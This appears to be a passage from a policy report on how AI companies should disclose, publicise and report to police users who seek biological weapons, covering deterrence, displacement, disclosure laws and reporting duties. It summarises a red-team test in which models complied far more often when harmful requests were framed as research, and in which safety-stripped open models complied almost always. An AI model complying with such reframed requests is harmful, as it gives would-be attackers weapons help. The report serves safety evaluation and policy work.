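Suspicion can even lead a state to start a biological weapons programme. Bertherat and her colleagues write that patchy knowledge of German sabotage against animals in the First World War stirred several other states' interest in such weapons. NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* warns of a new arms race. It cites Russia's 2022 claim, which the United States and Ukraine deny, that the United States backed the development of biological weapons in Ukraine, and 2024 satellite images showing a major expansion of a Russian laboratory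 with historic links to such weapons. Alex John London, another contributor to Paxton's collection, adds that states unsure of what AI can do may act even if the abilities they fear do not exist. A report that named a country and implied that Claude had brought it closer to a weapon would encourage fear of both that country's intentions and AI's abilities.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how deadly it can be to act on bad evidence about weapons. The journalist and terrorism researcher Peter Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the United States went to war on the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By his count, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

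A threat report would be only one piece of evidence for a government, and an unreliable one, because an AI company can often tell where a user claims to work but not what his government intends. Someone could also pose as a rival country's scientist to discredit that country. If the evidence is ambiguous, the company should therefore leave the country's name out of the public report and give it only to governments, which can compare the evidence with other intelligence. Governments can misread evidence too, as some did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but a mistake is easier to correct if the accusation hasn't been made public.

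### Organised groups

Terrorist groups usually have less money and fewer trained people than states, so Yassif and her co-authors think denial is the best strategy against them. Klempner (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that a lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. Punishment is less promising because some groups want to kill as many people as possible. Lewis also points out that terrorists are usually eager to claim their attacks, so they have little to fear from attribution.

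Bergen's history of failed weapons programmes supports this. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars, but its nerve gas killed only 13 people. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers recalled that people died in the blasts but not from the chlorine. Its successor, Islamic State, at one point controlled more people than live in New York City, but the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was at lower concentrations than armies used in the First World War.

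Nearly all of these were chemical weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about diseases. Aum tried several times to carry out large biological attacks but failed. Bergen himself doubts that the record will hold, because AI and synthetic biology could lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. Many terrorists would also know enough to take advantage of this. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and that most of those had scientific or technical degrees.

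Some groups already use AI for non-biological attacks, and GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, complains that AI companies focus on catastrophic risks and pay too little attention to terrorists' use of their models. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, after in-person training from members of Islamic State. A group that runs training courses presumably keeps track of which services are safe to use, so it might well hear of a company's bans even if none of its members read the company's report.

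Even terrorists who don't mind the world knowing about an attack afterwards need to keep it secret beforehand. Lewis notes that groups under pressure from security services often separate their members from one another and spend more time on training. These precautions slow them down and breed mistrust. If a group's members believed that one question to a chatbot could lead the police to all of them, they might have to give up chatbots or use them much more cautiously. Publicity about monitoring could therefore make the group less capable without changing its aims.

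But companies should be careful not to claim too much. In biodefence, deterrence by denial usually means vaccines and other measures that would make an attack fail. War on the Rocks, a defence website, has called this strategy more feasible than ever. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University disagrees. According to Paxton and Yassif's summary of her essay, she argues that defences are still weak and that claiming to be ready could encourage states and terrorists to develop the weapons. She would rather convince them that the weapons are too difficult and costly to be worth pursuing. An AI company could help by describing the obstacles its users ran into. In 1999, the opposite message, that biological weapons were easy to make, caught Zawahiri's attention.

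### A test of 27 models

A company that claimed its model always refused dangerous requests would probably be wrong. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a non-profit, launched a test of how AI models respond to people who want help with terrorism. The non-profit's director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*. The team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They asked each question without follow-up and varied whether the user stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or none.

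The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous but fulfilled it anyway. About a third of the answers gave more help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack than an ordinary search would. Changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions. Hadley gives no separate result for biology, and his example of usable instructions is about explosives, so the test does not show that any of the models would help someone make a pathogen.

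The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the team's list. Hadley regards every figure as a lower bound because a real user can rephrase a question and ask again. That is reasonable for measuring what the models will say, but the team didn't assess account monitoring, and each new attempt on a monitored service also risks a ban.

### Lone individuals

A person acting alone may want revenge or notoriety, or may just be curious. Few such people would read a 154-page threat report, though many might see a headline about it.

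Individuals have a poor record with biological weapons unless they are experts. Bergen describes ricin plots in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 by men with links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. None of them managed to use the poison. The main exception is Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government. The FBI concluded that he alone had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He already had the skills and access to secure laboratories, so losing a chatbot account would not have stopped him. But he had a career to lose, and he apparently wanted to avoid blame, since the letters carried slogans such as "Death to America". Fear of detection might deter somebody like him more than it would deter a terrorist who wants credit.

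Most people who want to kill choose an easier method than biological weapons. The gunman who attacked the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016 had no training from a terrorist group, yet he killed 49 people, about ten times as many as Bruce Ivins killed with anthrax letters in 2001. A would-be killer who gives up on biology may therefore turn to a gun, which would still be terrible but could not start a pandemic.

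### Do account bans punish anyone?

A ban without a report to the police mostly just denies the user access to the model. It can also punish a scientist who relied on Claude for her grant applications, or a reseller who loses the accounts he was selling, but it is hardly a punishment for someone planning a murder. The users OpenAI banned for asking about poisons and biological weapons apparently faced no other consequence.

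A referral to the police could lead to a search or an arrest, so it is the most serious threat a company can make against an individual. It deters people only where the police are willing to act. A researcher in a state laboratory has little to fear from that state's police, although other governments could refuse him a visa or sanction his institute. The police may also find that the user has committed no crime. Even then, a visit from a detective would probably worry most people more than an email about their account.

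A company could publish how many biological cases it reported to the police each year, and whether its reporting rules cover threats that are not yet imminent. This would let potential attackers know they might be reported, without the company having to describe any individual case.

### Where deterred users go

Displacement can easily cancel the benefit of deterrence. In the illustrative model of undetected attempts, publicity lowers the share of people who try from 20% to 15%. Among the 110 who consider an attempt, this reduces the number who try from 22 to 16.5, so 5.5 people are deterred. The net reduction in undetected attempts is 0.7. If more than 0.7 of the 5.5 deterred people (about 13%) make an undetected attempt elsewhere, publicity does more harm than good.

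More of them can move without cancelling the gain if the other service also catches people:

| Share of attempts the other service detects | Share of deterred people who can move before the gain vanishes |
|---|---|
| None, as with an open-weight model run at home | 13% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% |

Publicity compares better with secrecy if we also count people who move elsewhere after a ban. The company in the model bans 16 people under secrecy and 13.2 under publicity. Publicity also deters 5.5 people from trying, so 18.7 people might go elsewhere, only 2.7 more than under secrecy. If banned and deterred people are equally likely to make an undetected attempt elsewhere, that likelihood has to exceed about 26% before publicity does more harm than good. Banned users have already shown they are willing to try, so they may well be more likely to move than deterred people, which would raise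 the threshold further.

Open-weight models are the most worrying destination for attackers who move elsewhere, because nobody can ban the user. People can also remove a model's safety training and share the altered version. Tech Against Terrorism's test included two such models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Some terrorism researchers doubt that AI will transform terrorism, because terrorists have generally preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with most of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because an altered model on a private computer fits that description and is also hard to detect. The largest open-weight models need more computing power than an individual has at home, though somebody else could run one and sell access to it.

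The damage from displacement also depends on how much less capable the model attackers switch to is. In the CTC Sentinel article, Hadley cites a July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that month. British and American government testers found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average. The most capable American systems reached step 28.5.

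That is a large gap, but it concerns hacking, and the gap in biology could be smaller or larger. It also doesn't show how much help an attacker would need. An open model might be well behind the best closed ones and still give a trained biologist the help they need, while even the best closed model might not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill. Newer models may also have changed the gap since July. A comparison on biological tasks, using open models without their safety training, would be a better guide to displacement.

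### Who might change their mind

Disclosure is unlikely to deter a government that has decided to develop biological weapons, or a killer who expects to die in the attack. It could make a terrorist group more cautious about using monitored models if its members believe that police may investigate people who are banned. It could also discourage curious people and those with a passing grudge, although few of them could have built a weapon.

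The people most worth deterring may be those who help a weapons programme without sharing its aims. A reseller who provides scientists with forbidden accounts wants money, and might stop if he expected to be investigated. A civilian biologist on a state-funded project may want to publish abroad and travel to conferences. She may also not know what her work is for, as most of the scientists at Biopreparat did not. If she read that an AI company had found work like hers alarming, she might question her employer about it or choose another project, though in an authoritarian country she might not dare to do either.

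## Who should decide what stays secret?

For now, the company that discovers a misuse attempt mostly decides what other people learn about it. Anthropic published its five biology cases, while OpenAI kept quiet about the requests that the Wall Street Journal later reported. A company usually knows more about a case than anyone else, but it has a reputation and profits to protect.

### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

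Readers of a misuse report, including lawyers, learn that dangerous people use the product, and often that a safeguard failed. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) describes a lawsuit that British Columbia filed against OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026. The Canadian province alleges that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. Anything a company publishes about a suspicious user could become evidence in a case like this, so its lawyers may recommend silence even when its safety staff want to publish.

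A company can also benefit from publicising that it caught scientists doing alarming research, because this makes it look vigilant. Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that companies use internally, suggest that developers may improve their practices because they want to look "best in class". The same wish could lead a company to publicise its successes and omit its failures.

A threat report can also help a company win political arguments. Anthropic supported California's AI transparency law before it passed, and in its September report it argued for keeping records and checking users' identities, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. In the same report, Anthropic mentioned a competitor's more permissive model and accused Chinese rivals of copying Claude. When a US senator expressed alarm at Anthropic's espionage report in November 2025, Yann LeCun, then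 Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He meant that Anthropic was frightening politicians into passing rules that would wipe out open-source models.

LeCun had an interest in the argument too, since his employer released open models. If a report benefits its publisher, that is a good reason for someone else to check the facts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Anthropic's September report also included several findings that embarrassed the company.

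### Why silence is hard to interpret

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when a seller's silence reveals bad news. Suppose three AI companies know that their filters miss 1, 5 and 20 of every hundred dangerous requests, respectively. Readers know that each company has a figure and can't lie about it. The company with the best figure publishes it. Readers then estimate that the two silent companies miss 12.5 on average, so the one that misses 5 does better by publishing too. Readers can then infer that the last company is silent because its figure is the worst.

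Readers can't assume that a silent company has something to hide when a good company may also have a reason to stay silent. A good company might withhold a case because the police are still investigating, or because the details would help an attacker. A company with a terrible record can give the same explanations, and the second is unusually convincing because publishing biological details really is dangerous.

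An independent reader with access to the full records could tell whether an omission protected only the company, and would not have to read everything. If 30% of a company's omissions did, a reader who checked ten at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. The reader has to choose the ten, because a company could easily pick ten that were justified.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions are the closest existing example of an outside check on what a company keeps secret, but Anthropic decides whether to invite a review. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan have proposed compulsory independent audits for the largest developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Such audits would help here only if the auditors could see misuse records as well as safety test results.

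### From GPT-2 to legal duties

AI researchers had an early version of this dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. The company said it would not release the full model yet, because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

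Some researchers praised OpenAI for thinking about misuse before publishing GPT-2. Others complained that it had won publicity for a danger nobody else could check. Two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy of the full model by August 2019, so OpenAI's delay held back public access by a few months at most. GPT-2 now looks harmless, but outsiders at the time had to trust OpenAI's account of the risk, much as they now have to trust a company's account of a misuse attempt.

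The debate later turned to what companies should publish about the models they do release. In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks that year, setting out which abilities they considered dangerous and how they would respond. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

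Voluntary promises left a lot of room for interpretation. Transformer reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer normally describes such tests. Some people argued that the promise to the White House never required a safety report to be published at the same time as the model.

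None of these promises settled what a company should do when it discovered something dangerous. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked whether the company would tell the world, notify the government confidentially or "quietly patch it up before release". It proposed a national centre that would take voluntary reports from companies.

California made some reporting compulsory through an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency and incident reporting in June 2025, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York's legislature had also passed a bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace it entirely with California's text. The eventual compromise used much of California's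 wording but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### What the laws require

The table compares two state laws, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a bill before the US Congress. The EU code is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. It explains how companies can meet the EU AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

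| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Status, early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as mass harm from a weapon the model helped create | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from public records law, with anonymised annual totals from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
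| New York's RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same urgent cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Exempt from freedom of information law, with anonymised annual totals from 2028 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to someone's health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | Underlying duty in force since August 2025 |
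| AI Incident Reporting Act | Certain dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model, theft of a model, and some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | The US Secretary of Commerce | Exempt from federal and state disclosure laws, but the Secretary must tell congressional leaders about urgent reports and about supplements to earlier ones | Introduced on 25 June 2026 and sent to a House committee |

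A company that blocks a misuse attempt before it causes harm does not have to report it under either state law, or as a serious incident under the EU code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve a death or injury, one after someone tampers with or steals a model and the other after the developer loses control of it. A third involves a model that deceives its own developer. Only the remaining kind, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", covers a user seeking a biological weapon.

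The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. It must be something that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with the weapon, and information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions.

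The 24-hour rule in both laws applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a user's threat to poison two family members does not. The EU's threshold is much lower, since one death can be enough, but it still requires that someone be harmed. None of Anthropic's five cases would have required a report under these definitions, and neither would the case of the ChatGPT user who asked about ricin and talked about killing their parents, unless an attack followed.

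New York could close this gap without passing another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, says the new office can add reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require a yearly count of blocked biological misuse attempts. Without a rule like that, the states' annual totals could show no incidents in a year when companies banned hundreds of people.

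### A federal bill that counts some near misses

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House, comes closer to covering misuse attempts. It would require developers to report a serious harm that was reasonably likely but did not happen, if their own safeguards did not help prevent it. The bill's examples include cases where the user lacked the ability or intent to cause the harm.

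Under the near-miss rule, a company might have to report a case in which its chatbot gave a would-be attacker a workable plan for releasing a pathogen and he failed because he was clumsy in the laboratory. It would not have to report the case if a classifier had refused his first question. The rule therefore doesn't cover the chikungunya request, which the classifier blocked. The orthopoxvirus application got past the classifier, but nobody could say that a grant application was reasonably likely to lead to serious harm.

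Treating the two cases differently makes some sense, because an attack that failed by luck shows that a safeguard needs repair. But the government would not learn how many people had tried. If a classifier blocked a thousand attempts last year and ten thousand this year, officials would want to know about the increase, even though the classifier had worked perfectly.

The government could still learn of blocked attempts indirectly. The bill separately requires a report when a model could give people serious new help with biological weapons, and that report must name any known or suspected attacker. The Secretary of Commerce could also add new kinds of reportable incident.

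Moran's bill also tries to make companies less afraid to report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and governments could not use it to regulate the company, although they could act on information they had obtained independently. Some protection like this is probably necessary to keep lawyers from discouraging honest reports. But almost nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had responded properly. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, listed no amendments to the bill in July.

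### Redactions, false statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 regulates secrecy more closely in the documents it requires companies to publish. A company may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Anthropic and OpenAI could easily follow these rules in their voluntary threat reports too, though the law doesn't require it. But the law doesn't appoint anyone to read the full text, so a false explanation could go unnoticed.

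The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore say nothing about a series of serious misuse attempts, but it would take a legal risk by announcing that there had been none.

Employees who manage these risks have some protection if they disagree with their employer's silence. They can go to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have good reason to think the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. But this protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper, which is how the public learned about the ChatGPT requests.

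### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

The February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge did not involve biology, but it has changed the rules on when AI companies should call the police more than any biological case has. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier. About a dozen employees had reviewed the account's activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson, which is campaigning against OpenAI's handling of the case.

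O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canadian ministers that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning". The company had since relaxed its test, so a user might qualify for referral without mentioning a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. OpenAI had discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker was publicly named.

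O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had at least begun relaxing its test before the attack. It evidently did not apply the new test to accounts it had already banned. A company that lowers its threshold should review its earlier bans, at least for the most serious cases.

It is also unclear whether the new test covers biological requests. O'Leary's letter discusses "violent activities" and does not mention poisons or pathogens. The most alarming biological requests date from early 2026, around the time of the letter, and OpenAI did not refer those users to the police either.

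Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that a chatbot would have to interrupt anyone who expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure another person, and direct them to a crisis service with a human available. Companies would also have to publish safety plans, including risk assessments and evidence on whether their measures work, but the bill does not require them to report each incident.

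The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says a new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about signs that someone may kill or seriously harm another person. The guidelines could cover the ricin user, but probably not Anthropic's scientists, none of whom expressed a wish to hurt anybody.

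Bill C-34 was still before Parliament on 29 September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants changes to the Criminal Code as well, so that AI companies are clearly accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks the existing offences and the new bill would be enough. Officials told reporters that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*.

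### Should companies have to tell the police?

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that companies have missed warnings when reporting was voluntary. Investigators can also compare a chatbot conversation with criminal records and purchases that the company never sees. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, argues for enforceable duties, citing the gap between OpenAI's promises and its plans for keeping them.

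OpenAI's main argument for discretion is privacy. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and some would stop asking for help if they thought the police might read the conversation. OpenAI has also said that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. US privacy law may also encourage a narrow test for referrals. It lets communications companies voluntarily give a customer's messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but it is not settled whether the law covers chatbots.

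Bruno thinks a blanket duty to report disturbing conversations would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but he objects to a private threshold that nobody can examine. His objections are compatible with a narrow duty and a published threshold. Anthropic's proposed federal framework would let companies make most of this choice, because its incident rule does not cover an attempt that ends in a ban.

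US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images when they find them, but does not require them to search. One reason is that, under the Constitution, a search the government compels may need a warrant. A similar rule for biological weapons would not require companies to read everyone's conversations, which civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed. However, a company could escape the duty by barely looking, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

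The child abuse rule also shows how a false alarm can harm an innocent person. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

A more worrying case, from biology, began in 2004, when Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called the emergency services because his wife had died of heart failure. The police noticed laboratory equipment and harmless bacteria that he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. Prosecutors instead charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge did not dismiss the case until 2008.

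False alarms would greatly outnumber real threats unless experts checked each case first. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them are dangerous. If software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. If expert reviewers then clear 95% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 10% of the dangerous ones, about 50 innocent people and eight dangerous ones remain. The police could investigate 58 people, and might reasonably accept those odds when the danger is a pandemic.

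Companies that sell synthetic DNA already have a procedure for this. If an order looks dangerous, US government guidance advises them to follow up with the customer to establish who they are and what the DNA is for. If doubts remain, it advises them to contact an FBI specialist in weapons of mass destruction. A virologist can usually explain her work in one phone call, and the specialist is less likely than a local officer to mistake an ordinary experiment for a weapon.

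An AI company could not always copy this. If a user has said he wants to hurt people, the company should skip the step of asking him to explain himself, because that would warn him. If the user is a scientist in a state laboratory abroad, the local police may answer to the government that is paying for the research, so the company would do better to tell its own government, as Anthropic apparently did in the chikungunya case.

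A reporting duty could also drive people to services that nobody monitors. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told reporters that Bill C-34's restrictions on children would move them to "riskier, smaller platforms". A would-be poisoner who feared a visit from the police would have an even stronger reason to switch. Careful attackers would leave first, and the duty would mostly catch impulsive people, some of whom would probably stay, since people still incriminate themselves in text messages.

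Biosecurity specialists have suggested measures that depend less on the police. Andrew Weber, for example, has proposed admitting only trusted researchers, which would reduce the number of strangers whose intentions a company has to guess. Reporting to the police is most useful when these measures fail, such as when an ordinary user asks for a poison and names a victim.

A narrow duty to report seems better than leaving the decision entirely to companies or making them report everything suspicious. Companies should have to report a user who seeks a biological weapon and shows an intention to harm someone, whether or not the danger is imminent. Ambiguous research should go first to expert reviewers and then, if doubts remain, to a specialist government office. Scientists should have a chance to explain their work before they lose a grant or a visa over it.

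### Dividing up the decision

Giving the whole decision to a government would create different problems. A government may want to hide its own failure to act on a warning, or to publicise a case because it embarrasses a rival country. It also has limited power to keep a secret once several people know it. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article, which the dispute had made famous.

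Companies, legislators and security agencies are each better placed to make different parts of the decision. Only the company has seen the conversation, so it has to decide within hours whether to ban the user or call the police. Legislators can decide in advance which cases companies must report and what totals they must publish, without knowing any dangerous details. Police and security agencies can ask for a delay in publication while they investigate, but the delay should have an end date that someone outside the investigation can review.

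The independent reader should not depend on the company's goodwill. The job could be paid for as in New York's law, which makes large developers cover the cost of the new office in proportions that the state decides. To encourage candour, the system could borrow from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have reported their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes lessons for other pilots. The aviation regulator generally does not fine a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. Pilots might say much less if they had to report directly to the agency that can take away their licences, and AI companies would probably also say less to a regulator that could punish them.
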